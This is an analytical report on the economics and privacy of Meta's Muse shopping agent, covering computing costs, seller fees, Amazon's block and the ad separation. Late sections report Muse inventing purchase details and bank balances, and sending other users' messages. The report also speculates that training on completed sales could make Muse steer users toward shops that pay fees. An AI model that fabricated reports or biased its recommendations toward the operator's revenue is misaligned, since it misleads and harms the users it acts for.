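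Ember is the best evidence that the tenfold target is realistic. Meta released it 19 days after the call and designed it for the repetitive work that agents do. The 20-step errand that costs 37 cents on Spark costs about 2.5 cents on Ember, a fifteenfold reduction. Spark 1.3, released six days before Muse, had the same standard price as the July version, so Ember cut Meta's price for this kind of work by more than the targeted tenfold in about two months.

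But Spark is the more capable model, so Meta cannot replace it everywhere. If Ember handled four-fifths of errands and Spark the rest, the average cost would fall to about 9 cents, a quarter of what it was. For a tenfold reduction, Meta would have to give Ember about 96% of the errands. Ember would also have to complete them, because a failed errand costs money and the user may ask Muse to try again.

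Meta may close this gap with better small models. Zuckerberg told analysts that a small model as intelligent as Wonder, but cheaper, would arrive soon. He may have meant Ember, which scored well below Wonder on the Intelligence Index, or a later model, which Meta still has most of a year to release.

An older claim, that Spark made a tenfold saving in computing power over Llama 4 Maverick, is less relevant because the saving was in training. The newsletter Analytics Drift argued in April that this saving meant Meta could afford to give Spark away, but a model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to run, especially if it writes a lot before each answer.

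People may also use more tokens as the price falls. Meta wants Muse to take on longer projects, listen through glasses and suggest work unprompted. If each token cost a tenth as much but each user needed three times as many, the cost per user would fall by 70% instead of 90%.

Zuckerberg's target allows for either outcome because he did not say whether Meta would measure efficiency per token, per completed errand or per user. Only the cost per user determines whether subscriptions can pay for Muse. That cost includes the virtual machines, which a smaller model does not make cheaper.

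### An illustrative calculation

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people subscribe to Muse. Suppose 5% of 10 million accounts subscribe, and four people choose the $20 plan for each one who chooses the $100 plan. That gives 400,000 people paying $240 a year and 100,000 paying $1,200. Together they pay $216 million a year, an average of $432 each.

The other 9.5 million accounts pay nothing. The table shows how much of the $216 million would remain after paying for their computing, ignoring for now the computing that subscribers use.

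| Monthly computing cost per free account | Yearly cost of all free accounts | Left over now | Left over after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $114 million | $102 million | $205 million |
| $2 | $228 million | −$12 million | $193 million |
| $5 | $570 million | −$354 million | $159 million |
| $10 | $1,140 million | −$924 million | $102 million |

Meta breaks even if the computing for each free account costs about $1.90 a month. If computing costs fell tenfold, Meta could afford free accounts that cost up to $19 a month today.

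With a billion accounts and the same proportions, subscriptions would bring in $21.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of Meta's annual advertising revenue at its third-quarter rate. But every other amount in the table would also grow a hundredfold. At $5 per free account, the loss would grow from $354 million to $35.4 billion. If costs fell to a tenth of that level, Meta would have a surplus of $15.9 billion. More users do not help Meta break even unless they lower the cost per user or are more likely to subscribe.

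The errand example gives an idea of where Meta might fall in the table. If the quarter of account holders who use Muse on a given day each gave it one 20-step errand, the average account would cost about $2.80 a month at Spark's developer prices, which is above the break-even point, or 19 cents at Ember's, which is far below it. Background work and virtual machines would add to both figures, but Meta's actual cost per token could be well below its developer prices.

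The result is worse once subscribers' own computing is counted. If they used computing worth half of what they paid, only $108 million would remain, and Meta would break even if each free account cost about 95 cents. If they used computing worth all of what they paid, nothing would remain to cover free accounts. SemiAnalysis' findings about ChatGPT and Claude suggest that Meta should take this possibility seriously.

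The result also depends heavily on the share of people who pay. If 1% paid instead of 5%, a billion accounts would bring in $4.3 billion a year, and the break-even point would fall to about 36 cents a month. Five percent may be too high for an agent used around the world, because the free plan covers what most people need and Meta would have to find many of its next 990 million users in countries where $20 is a large monthly expense. Zuckerberg hopes that Meta's glasses will attract more subscribers, and Wonder might too.

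The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha is more optimistic, noting that a Power subscriber pays $240 a year, 3.6 times the $67 or so that Meta earns from the average daily user of its apps. The comparison is accurate, but only a minority of users will subscribe. The subscriptions in the example above average $21.60 a year per account, less than a third of that $67.

Serving free users also has a cost that would not appear in Muse's accounts. As long as other companies are offering to buy Meta's computing capacity at a profit to Meta, Meta could sell the computing time it gives to free users.

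### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has not published how many paying subscribers it has, how they are split between Power and Maximum, or how many cancel. It also has not said how many tokens a typical free user consumes, what it costs to process a million tokens, or what it spends on each virtual machine. Without a starting figure for the cost per user, outsiders will not be able to check whether Meta has met the tenfold target.

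Meta's financial reports will not show how much Muse earns as long as the company combines it with other products. In October its finance chief, Susan Li, said that the apps' "other revenue" had grown by 59%, mainly because of paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions, but she did not report Muse separately. A week after launching Muse, Meta announced Meta One, a range of subscriptions for businesses, creators and heavy users of AI, with prices from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). Growth in "other revenue" could therefore come from products unrelated to Muse.

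Zuckerberg does not expect subscriptions to pay for everyone's computing. In a September interview with the journalist Alex Heath, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), he said that Muse could offset its costs by helping people save and earn money, and that Meta could eventually take a small fee from their purchases.

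## Will sellers pay when Muse buys from them?

In September Zuckerberg said Meta might eventually take a small fee from purchases. By the October results call, he wanted to collect it sooner. Shops that make their money from completed sales have good reason to accept such a fee if Muse brings them customers they would otherwise have missed. Amazon, which also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertisements that an agent can ignore, has blocked Muse from its store. Modest fees could pay for much of Muse's computing but would fall far short of the several hundred dollars a year that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn from each American user.

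### The planned fee

Meta plans to charge the business, and only when Muse has helped complete a sale. In the pottery example, Muse might look at six shops and buy a $60 set of tools from one of them. Only that shop would owe Meta a share of the $60. The user would pay Meta nothing, although shops could raise their prices to recover some of the fee.

On the October call, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether Meta could still build a large audience before trying to make money, as it usually does, given how much more an agent costs to run. Zuckerberg answered that Meta would work on revenue "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", Sunny K S reported. Zuckerberg cited the computing bill and the amount of shopping people were already doing. Meta had been less direct before the launch. When an analyst asked whether it would charge its commerce partners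 for agent tools, Chad Heaton, Meta's vice president of finance, began his answer with the company's advertising products, according to EcommerceBytes' *Facebook Founder Sees Agentic Shopping as an Ecommerce Opportunity*.

Meta has not announced a rate or a start date, or explained what counts as helping. Someone might ask Muse to compare kilns on Monday and buy one directly from the shop on Tuesday, and the shop would probably say it made the sale itself. Returns raise a similar problem, because a shop that has refunded a customer will not want to pay a fee on the sale.

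Meta also needs a way to make sellers pay. Muse uses an ordinary browser, so it can buy from shops that have never agreed to pay Meta a fee. Shops that refuse the fee have little reason to reconsider if Muse keeps buying from them, but if Muse avoids them, users get fewer choices from an agent that should be working for them. The easiest solution is for Meta to offer paying shops something extra, such as a faster checkout that loses fewer orders.

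### Early shopping figures

Shopping was the most common use of Muse in October, and Zuckerberg said the average purchase was over $200. He gave no total, but if one account in four had made a single purchase of that size, Muse would have handled about $500 million of sales in its first six weeks.

The average also gives little idea of a typical order. Nine orders of $50 and one holiday booking of $1,550 average $200. If a few large travel bookings raised the average in this way, most shops would see much smaller sales, and airlines and hotels would matter more to Meta's plan than the sellers of pottery tools.

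Stripe's decision to raise credit limits in the first week is a sign of real demand, since Stripe had its own money at risk. But Zuckerberg did not say how much the limits rose, and Stripe declined to comment, according to Osmonbekov. Early users of a new agent are also likely to be more comfortable spending through it than later users.

Surveys of AI shopping are an even rougher guide. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that about half of holiday shoppers in a November National Retail Federation survey planned to use AI in some way to help them buy things. That includes people who ask a chatbot for gift ideas and then go to a shop themselves, and Meta would earn no fee from most of them.

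### When a fee is worth paying

A seller gains from Muse only if it brings orders the seller would not have had anyway. Sunny K S makes this point about merchants in general.

Suppose a shop makes $20 of profit on a $200 order before any fee, and Muse sends it 100 orders a month. If Meta charges a 3% fee, the shop pays $6 an order, or $600 a month. If 30 of the 100 customers would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the shop gains 30 × $20 = $600 and breaks even. With 60 such customers it is $600 better off, and with 10 it is $400 worse off.

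At a 10% fee, the same shop would break even only if all 100 orders were new. Sellers of software or cosmetics, who keep more of each sale, could afford that rate, but most grocers could not.

Shops will find it hard to tell which Muse orders they would have received anyway. Advertisers have the same problem, and they often withhold an ad from a random group of people and compare sales. Meta could hardly do the same with Muse, because hiding a good shop from a random group of users would give them worse advice. It may have to persuade sellers with less exact evidence, such as a rise in total orders after a shop connects to Muse.

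### Shopify opens its stores

Shopify provides the software that many merchants use to run their own online shops. It earns more when those shops sell more, and it loses little if the buyer is an agent. In September its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Muse users would be able to pay with Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, in all Shopify stores. Muse can also search those stores and negotiate prices under the deal, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*.

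This offer is attractive to small merchants. A potter with an online shop cannot match a large retailer's advertising budget, but an agent that reads every product description might still find the potter's bowls.

Negotiation could reduce the benefit to sellers. If Muse talks a shop down by 5% on the $200 order above, the shop's profit falls from $20 to $10. A 3% fee on the reduced price takes another $5.70 and leaves the shop with $4.30. A person might not bother to haggle over $10, but an agent can ask every time with almost no effort from its user.

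Shopify's agreement to open its stores gives Muse a large number of shops where checkout should work reliably, which Meta needs before it can charge anyone. It does not show that Shopify's merchants will pay Meta's fee, because they have not publicly agreed to anything and Meta had not yet set a price when Lütke made the announcement.

### Amazon's block

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the agent entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), but Meta refused (MediaPost, 2026, *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent*). After the block, people who tried to check out at Amazon through Muse saw an error message.

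Amazon said that Muse's access would violate its user agreements and cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. These concerns are reasonable. To place an order, an agent generally has to act inside the customer's account, where it may be able to see addresses and past purchases. The shop may not know that an agent is using the account unless the agent identifies itself.

Amazon also has a commercial reason, because sellers pay it to place their products prominently in search results. A person looking for a kettle sees those advertisements first and may click on one. Muse can ignore them and find the cheapest kettle that suits its user. Amazon would still earn something from the sale, but sellers would have less reason to pay for a prominent place.

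Figures for Amazon's advertising revenue differ because they cover different periods. Herrera gives $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of Amazon's yearly revenue, without naming the year, but the amount fits calendar 2025. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) gives $78 billion for the latest 12 months that Amazon had reported by late November 2026. With either figure, Amazon has far more to lose from agents than it could gain from a few extra orders.

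Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, played down the threat in October. Without naming Muse, he told investors that few customers were buying through outside shopping agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". He may be right about the quality, but the low number of buyers is weak evidence of what customers want, since Amazon had by then been turning Muse's users away for more than a month.

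### Talks between Amazon and Meta

In November Jassy said at a conference held by the news site Semafor that Amazon might let outside agents in if they provided a "fair exchange of value". On 25 November Herrera reported that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, mainly how to handle search results and advertising. Herrera's sources expected any deal to need the approval of both chief executives. Both companies declined to comment, and neither had announced a deal by early December.

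The choice of subjects suggests that money is a bigger obstacle than security. A secure connection that identified Muse as an agent would resolve much of Amazon's concern about safety, but it would not replace lost advertising revenue.

Amazon and Meta may find it hard to agree on a fee, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a seller pays Amazon $1 for each click on its advertisement, and one click in ten leads to a $200 sale. Amazon then earns $10 in advertising per sale. If Muse makes the purchase without clicking on an advertisement, Amazon loses that $10, and with a 3% fee, Amazon or the seller would also owe Meta $6. Amazon could reasonably argue that Meta should be paying Amazon.

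Meta might give up its fee at Amazon, share it, or let Muse show some sponsored products. Each option would make purchases at Amazon less profitable for Meta than purchases at an ordinary shop, and showing sponsored products would also complicate Meta's promise of an agent without ads.

Amazon's executives also worry that Muse would show customers poor search results and that agents would weaken Amazon's relationship with shoppers. 杨 (2026) suggests in *消息称亚马逊与 Meta 洽谈合作，或将开放商城给 Muse AI 购物助手* that Amazon may prefer to wait until Muse is more mature, because Amazon would have to calm customers and sellers whenever the agent ordered the wrong thing. Amazon is also developing its own AI shopping tools, and waiting gives it more time to improve them.

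Amazon could lose orders by waiting. If people get used to asking Muse for things, and Muse can buy them from Walmart or a Shopify store, some orders that used to go to Amazon will go to those sellers instead. Meta is in a hurry because users will quickly notice if its shopping agent can't use America's largest online store.

### Walmart's gateway

Walmart has taken a position between Shopify's welcome and Amazon's refusal. In October it launched Agent Gateway, a service that connects outside assistants to its online store, and in November it opened its Black Friday offers to Muse. Muse can search and compare products but cannot see a customer's Walmart shopping history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

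Walmart also decides which products Muse gets to choose from. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that neither shoppers nor the sellers on Walmart's site can see how Walmart ranks products. A user who asks for the best toaster under $50 may get the best of those Walmart supplied to Muse, but there might be a better one further down Walmart's catalogue.

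This control is valuable to a retailer because a shop that writes the list can favour its own brands or its most profitable products. It could in principle also sell places on the list, as it does in search results. A similar arrangement might suit Amazon. Users would be worse off, because the more a store shapes the list, the less they benefit from Muse's judgement. Muse could reduce the harm by comparing lists from several stores, which is one more reason Amazon's absence matters.

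### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta would like to replace separate arrangements of this kind with a common standard. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in October that the company was working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a shared set of rules for how a consumer's agent can deal securely with a business's agent.

Muse now works through a shop's website page by page. With the protocol, it could send the shop's agent a request, such as a gift for a potter for up to $60, delivered by Friday. The shop's agent would reply with products, prices and delivery dates. Muse would choose a product and order it once the user approved. Li expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

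The change should suit both sides. Muse would read far fewer pages, so each errand would need less computing. Shops would get some of the transparency that Amazon complained was missing. According to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, companies that use the protocol will be able to tell bots from human visitors and track what an agent does on their websites. Stripe is also taking part, as is Sierra, a start-up co-founded by Bret Taylor, who leads the effort.

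Taylor also chairs OpenAI, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined when the group announced its plans in early October. Google has announced its own commerce protocol, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026). Large retailers can afford to support several standards. A small shop will probably use whatever its software provider has built in, which gives Shopify much influence over the outcome.

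The protocol alone will not earn Meta anything. It is an open standard, so a rival's agent could use it to reach the same shops and charge them less, or nothing. Meta can keep its fee only if Muse brings shops enough customers that they would rather pay than lose those sales.

### Who keeps the customer

Sellers may worry less about a 3% fee than about losing direct contact with their customers. When someone visits a shop's website, the shop can suggest matching products, offer a loyalty card and learn what the person looked at but did not buy. When Muse places the order, the shop may get little more than a payment and a delivery address. The next time the customer wants pottery tools, they will ask Muse and may not remember which shop sold them the last set.

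Osmonbekov notes that this would give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend their money. That influence would also help Meta charge sellers higher fees. Even if the protocol is open, a shop that gets 40% of its orders through Muse will find it much harder to refuse a higher fee than one that gets 2%, because more of its customers are used to Muse.

Li accepted that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses that are wary of giving up their customer relationships. She expects more of them to join once agents have shown they can operate safely. But safety would address only part of their objection, because even an agent that never made a mistake would stand between the shop and its customer, and people would probably use it more than one that did make mistakes.

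Well-known brands can most easily refuse to pay, because people ask for them by name and Muse has to find them somewhere. Sellers of interchangeable goods, such as phone cables, lack this leverage. But they often already depend on a marketplace like Amazon for customers, so they may have little direct relationship with those customers to lose.

### How much fees could bring in

Zuckerberg has called the fee small, so this estimate assumes 3%. If a quarter of Muse's 10 million accounts each made twelve $200 purchases a year, 2.5 million people would spend $2,400 each, or $6 billion in total. Meta's share would be $180 million, about as much revenue as it takes in every six hours. That works out to $72 for each person who shops and $18 for each account.

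The table shows how the result changes with the rate. The last column gives the yearly purchases each account would have to make for Meta to earn $300 from fees alone. The $300 is a low reading of the "several hundreds of dollars" in Zuckerberg's forecast.

| Fee | Yearly fees on $6 billion of sales | Fees per account | Purchases per account needed for $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 million | $6 | $30,000 |
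| 3% | $180 million | $18 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $300 million | $30 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $600 million | $60 | $3,000 |

At 3%, the average account would have to buy $10,000 of goods and services a year through Muse, compared with the $600 assumed in the example. If only a quarter of users shopped, those users would have to spend an average of $40,000 each, or nearly four $200 purchases a week.

Forecasts of the whole market make this look even harder. In a 2025 report, Morgan Stanley estimated that shopping by AI agents could reach $190–385 billion in the United States by 2030, or 10–20% of all online spending. That implies total online spending of about $1.9 trillion, or roughly $7,000 per American adult. The average Muse user would therefore have to spend more through the agent than the average adult spends online in total. Some will, particularly if they book travel with it, but Meta cannot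 expect that of users in general.

Even if Muse handled every purchase in Morgan Stanley's forecast, a 3% fee would earn Meta between $5.7 billion and $11.6 billion a year, or 2–5% of its advertising revenue at the third-quarter rate. The forecast predates Muse and could prove too low. But for 3% fees to equal a tenth of Meta's advertising revenue, Muse would have to handle about $840 billion of purchases a year, more than twice Morgan Stanley's upper figure.

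Fees look much better as a way to pay for computing. A 3% fee on a $200 purchase brings in $6, while a 20-step errand costs about 37 cents at Spark's developer prices. The fee from one purchase could therefore cover sixteen errands, including those that end without a sale, or about 240 on Ember. Unlike a flat subscription, fees also grow as people shop more.

These fees could change the earlier calculation about free users. If 5% of accounts subscribed, Meta could afford to spend about $1.90 a month on each free account. Adding $180 million of fees raises that to about $3.50, before counting the subscribers' own computing. One errand a day from each of Muse's daily users would cost about $2.80 a month per account on Spark, so the fees could turn a loss on those errands into a small surplus even if computing costs didn't fall.

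In that example, subscriptions bring in $21.60 a year per account and fees bring in $18, for a total of about $40. Higher fees on travel and other large purchases could add to this, as could subscriptions from business owners. But to reach $300, Meta would probably also need Muse to make its advertising more valuable.

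## Can Muse stay apart from Meta's advertising?

Muse could raise Meta's advertising revenue without showing advertisements, because users tell it what they want to buy. At launch, Meta promised to keep that information away from its advertising systems. None of the privacy faults reported since involved Muse data reaching those systems. But Meta can change its policy, and it has more to gain from doing so if Muse earns little from subscriptions and fees.

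### What Meta has promised

In its launch announcement, Meta said that Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its ad systems. That promise covers most of what an advertiser would want to know, including data from connected services such as email. Axios also reported that Muse carried no advertisements at launch, but that report does not commit Meta to keeping it ad-free.

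The promise limits what Muse passes to advertising, but Muse can still use information from Meta's other apps. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The promise also doesn't explicitly cover facts about the account, such as how often a person uses Muse or how much they spend through it. Meta may keep those facts away from advertising too, but it doesn't say so in the promise.

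The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". Muse's users have to trust Meta to keep it, because they do not yet have a technical safeguard, such as encryption with a key only they hold, that would prevent Meta from reading their data.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI, its older chatbot, to target ads, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells encrypted email, so it gains from publicising such changes. Someone who asks Meta AI about pottery kilns may later see ads for kilns, but asking Muse the same question should have no such effect, so anyone who uses both has to remember which one they are talking to. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, points out that some of Muse's protections do not apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook,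 Instagram or its own app.

### Training on conversations

Meta can train its models on what people say to Muse unless they turn this off. Many people never change default settings, so Meta will probably collect far more conversations than if it asked first.

Meta's usual terms for AI features are broad. According to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), the company uses what people share with these features "to improve our products and for other purposes". In November 2025, Meta added that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI. The page predates Muse, so it is better evidence of Meta's usual practice than of Muse's own terms. If the same rule applies to Muse, a user who asks for help answering a friend's message may also be giving Meta the friend's words, and the friend has no setting to prevent this.

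Training a model on many people's conversations improves its answers, but unlike ad targeting, it does not produce a list of people who want a kiln. Training could still help advertising indirectly. In July, Meta (2026) told analysts that language models give its recommendation systems a deeper understanding of people's interests and goals. In October, Zuckerberg said Meta had begun testing whether Muse Wonder could improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems on its own, according to the Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网. A model that has learned how people choose products from millions of errands might be better at that work. Meta could then benefit from the conversations without sending any of them to its ad systems.

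### Advertising revenue without advertisements

Meta would gain much more by using individual conversations to choose who sees which advertisement. Suppose a pottery shop makes $20 of profit on each sale. If it advertises to 1,000 Instagram users with a general interest in crafts and one buys, the advertisements are worth at most $20 to the shop. If Meta instead shows them to 1,000 people who have just asked Muse about pottery tools, perhaps five will buy, and the advertisements are worth up to $100. Shops bid against each other for advertising space, so Meta would collect much of the difference.

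Muse could also help Meta show that its advertisements work. Someone might see an advertisement for a kiln on Instagram on Monday and ask Muse to buy the kiln on Friday. If Meta can connect the two events, it can credit the advertisement with the sale, and the shop may be willing to spend more on advertising.

Some of this information could reach Meta without Muse sharing it. Many online shops report purchases to Meta to measure their advertising. When Muse buys from one of them with the user's email address, the shop might report that sale like any other. Meta's promise covers what Muse shares, so it would not prevent this.

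But Muse could also reduce Meta's advertising revenue. If a shop would have paid Meta $10 for advertising to win a $200 order, and Muse instead brings it that order for a 3% fee, Meta earns $6 instead of $10. People who leave their shopping to an agent may also spend less time looking at advertisements. Meta therefore has reason to want Muse's information for advertising, both to earn more from advertisements and to make up for any revenue it loses to Muse.

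### The option to connect Muse

When Zuckerberg listed revenue sources in October, he described connecting Muse to Meta's content and ads as the user's choice. In 东方财富网's translation, he does not say whether the option already existed, whether it would be off by default, or whether Muse would share whole conversations or only a short list of interests.

The connection is compatible with the launch promise if users have to turn it on themselves, because they have then asked Muse to share the data. If Meta turned it on by default, with an opt-out, the company would be going back on what it told users when they signed up.

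The default setting would also greatly affect revenue. Suppose again that the average Muse user already brings Meta $300 a year in advertising. The table shows how much the connection would add per Muse account, including the accounts of people who don't use it.

| Increase in advertising revenue per connected user | 10% of users connect | 50% connect | 90% connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.50 | $7.50 | $13.50 |
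| 15% | $4.50 | $22.50 | $40.50 |
| 30% | $9.00 | $45.00 | $81.00 |

An increase of 15% is plausible but uncertain. In July, Meta reported a rise of about that size in Facebook conversions, but it came from better advertising models, not from Muse. With a 15% increase, the connection would bring in $4.50 per account if one user in ten turned it on, and $40.50 if Meta turned it on for everyone and one in ten turned it off. The larger amount would roughly double revenue per account, since subscriptions and fees bring in about $40 in the earlier example, and the connection would need little extra computing.

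Even so, Muse would remain far below $300 per account. If 90% of users were connected, Meta would have to nearly double its advertising revenue from each of them to make up the remaining $260.

### How fees could bias recommendations

The planned fee on sales would give Meta a financial interest in what Muse recommends, even if Muse never shows an advertisement. Suppose one shop sells a set of pottery tools for $60 and pays no fee, while another sells the same set for $62 and pays 3%. The user should buy from the cheaper shop, but Meta earns $1.86 only if Muse chooses the other one.

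Muse could learn to favour shops that pay Meta without anyone at Meta telling it to. Meta might give those shops a faster checkout, so that Muse completed more purchases there. If Meta then trained the model to repeat whatever had led to completed purchases, Muse would learn to prefer those shops. In the same way, it could learn to suggest a new kettle when a $2 part would repair the old one.

This kind of bias is harder to notice than an advertisement, which usually has a label. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may make people think the software has a duty to act in their best interest. A lawyer has such a duty to a client and can be punished for taking secret payments from the other side. Muse's users mostly have to rely on Meta's word or check the prices themselves.

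Meta could reduce the problem by hiding the fees from Muse, showing them to users and letting outsiders test the recommendations. Charging every paying shop the same rate would help less, because Meta would still have a reason to steer users away from shops that pay nothing. The risk of losing users over bad advice should discourage Meta from steering people towards much worse deals, but it protects them less against a $2 difference that few would notice.

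### What the Confidential VM would hide

Meta plans to replace some of its promises with encryption. In Muse Confidential VM, only the user would hold the key to the whole machine, including their conversations with Muse. Meta told Axios that it aimed to release this version before the end of 2026. On the 21 October results call, Zuckerberg said it was coming soon.

Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them, so an agent that works overnight in someone else's data centre needs more protection. One option is confidential computing, which uses processors that keep a program's memory hidden even from the company that runs the machine. Meta already offers private processing for some AI features in WhatsApp, and Fried reports that it is preparing a similar option for its glasses.

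If the Confidential VM works as Meta describes, neither the company nor a dishonest employee could read a user's emails, documents or conversations with Muse. Meta therefore could not train models on them or pass them to its ad systems, even if it later changed its policy.

Meta would still know who had an account and how heavily they used it, since it has to count tokens to enforce the weekly limits. To collect its fees, it would also have to learn from Muse or the sellers which sales Muse had led to and how much they were worth. Payments to a pharmacy, a maternity shop and a divorce lawyer would reveal a lot about someone, even if all their conversations were secret. The shops and email services that Muse deals with would see what they see now.

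The Confidential VM also does not protect people who never chose to use Muse. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, told Fried that Meta's products put microphones and cameras in everyday devices and that confidential processing does not solve this. His objection will matter more as Muse moves to glasses and the Charm, whose cameras can record anyone nearby.

### Security faults

People who give Muse access to their email need to trust Meta's engineering as well as its intentions. In September an outside researcher used Meta's bug bounty programme to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta then strengthened its safety warning, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

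A month later, Meta suspended a feature that let people share their Muse chats. Researchers had been able to access 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents, according to Washenko's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026).

In November, Meta employees were complaining about Muse. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by staff who had received messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. One man used Muse to get weather and tide reports for fishing trips. It added the balances of Capital One and Charles Schwab accounts to its usual message, although he had never discussed banking with it. He was afraid the accounts belonged to someone else.

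Muse may have mixed up its users, or it may have invented the balances, as language models sometimes do. Reuters also found that Muse had made up information about purchases. An invented balance does not expose anyone's account, but it is still a serious mistake for an agent that people trust with money.

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called these incidents isolated. They may be, but Meta had only about 66,000 employees at the end of September. If ten of them had received someone else's messages, the same rate among 10 million users would affect about 1,500 people. The rate for the public could be much lower, since employees may use Muse more heavily or test unfinished versions.

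### Default settings

Meta gains nothing from faults like these, so it has good reason to fix them. Its default settings are better evidence of how it might treat data that advertisers would value. One employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Muse could have read the message without breaking Signal's encryption, because a phone decrypts a message before showing it in a notification.

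Citing Wired, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* that security researchers had also found that the app extracted information about users' personal contacts.

In July Meta tried a similar approach with its image model, Muse Image. The law firm CMS says a new feature let the model draw on people's public posts without asking them first. Users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta dropped it after three days. Public criticism can therefore make Meta reverse a decision quickly, but in that case people could see the pictures. They would find it much harder to notice a change in how Meta chose their advertisements.

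### Trust after the August settlement

A few weeks before launching Muse, Meta agreed to the settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health. The states had accused it of misleading the public about harm to young users. The case was not about Muse, which is only for adults, and settling is not the same as losing in court. But the case is relevant because it concerned whether people could trust what Meta said about its products, and they now have to decide whether to trust its promise about advertising. The New Mexico penalty is more relevant because it came from a privacy case.

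In *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?*, Hutchinson (2026) lists earlier accusations that Meta misused people's data and argues that they reflect a company that puts innovation ahead of safety. Fried thinks Meta can close the "trust gap" only by building a new track record, which will take time.

Distrust has not stopped Muse from growing. New users were more likely to keep using it in early December than in September, even though most of these reports appeared in between. But the retention figures leave out people who distrusted Meta too much to sign up, and they do not show how many users left their email or bank accounts unconnected.

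### Whether the separation helps the revenue plan

For now, the separation probably helps Meta. Muse needs access to email, calendars and payment details to do the errands that could earn fees, and people are more likely to grant it if they don't expect that information to shape the ads they see. Advertising also pays for Muse's expansion, so Meta does not immediately need more revenue from each user.

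Keeping Muse separate from Meta's advertising could become expensive later. Suppose Muse earns $40 a year per account on its own, and Meta could add another $40 by connecting nearly everyone to its advertising. Meta would make more money by connecting them unless about half of Muse's users left in protest. If Muse already earned $300 per account from subscriptions and fees, losing about 12% of its users would cancel the gain.

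The promise is therefore safest if Muse becomes a good business without advertising. If sellers refuse to pay and few people subscribe, Meta will need advertising revenue more and have less to lose by breaking the promise. If Meta releases the Confidential VM, it would protect the people who choose to use it from that change of policy.

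## Can the returns cover the 2026 capital spending?

Meta expects to spend about $140 billion on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, nearly twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. Over an assumed six-year life, those assets would cost about $23 billion a year, before electricity, staff and other running costs. At its October size, Muse might bring in less than 2% of that annual cost. With a billion accounts, it could bring in more than the full $23 billion a year, but much of the equipment may be near the end of its life by then. Advertising will therefore have to earn most of the return. It may already be doing so, though Meta's accounts do not show how much of its growth comes from AI.

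### How the plan grew

In October 2025, before giving a figure, Meta said its capital expenditure would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Spending rose by about $33 billion in 2025, from about $39 billion to about $72 billion, so the phrase implied more than $105 billion for 2026. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the company's computing needs had grown even since the previous quarter.

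Meta gave its first range in January 2026 and has raised at least one end of it three times since.

| Date | Expected capital expenditure for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "notably larger" growth than in 2025 | none |
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

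Some of the increase buys no extra computing power. Meta (2026) attributed April's revision mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data centre costs for capacity in later years. At higher component prices, Meta has to earn more from the same number of servers to cover its spending.

The "over $130 billion" figure that circulated around Muse's launch in September most likely came from Meta's July spending range, which was still in force. That figure is the bottom of the range, and Meta thought it might spend up to $15 billion more.

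Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September. To reach the bottom of its October range, it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Reaching the top would take $59 billion.

Meta has given no spending range for 2027, but it expects to keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects, according to Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). Li said in July that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as it could in 2026 and 2027. Meta is preparing land, power and networks now for 2028 and later, and will decide on servers nearer the time. It could therefore cut back fairly easily from 2028, but a sharp fall in 2027 would contradict its present plans.

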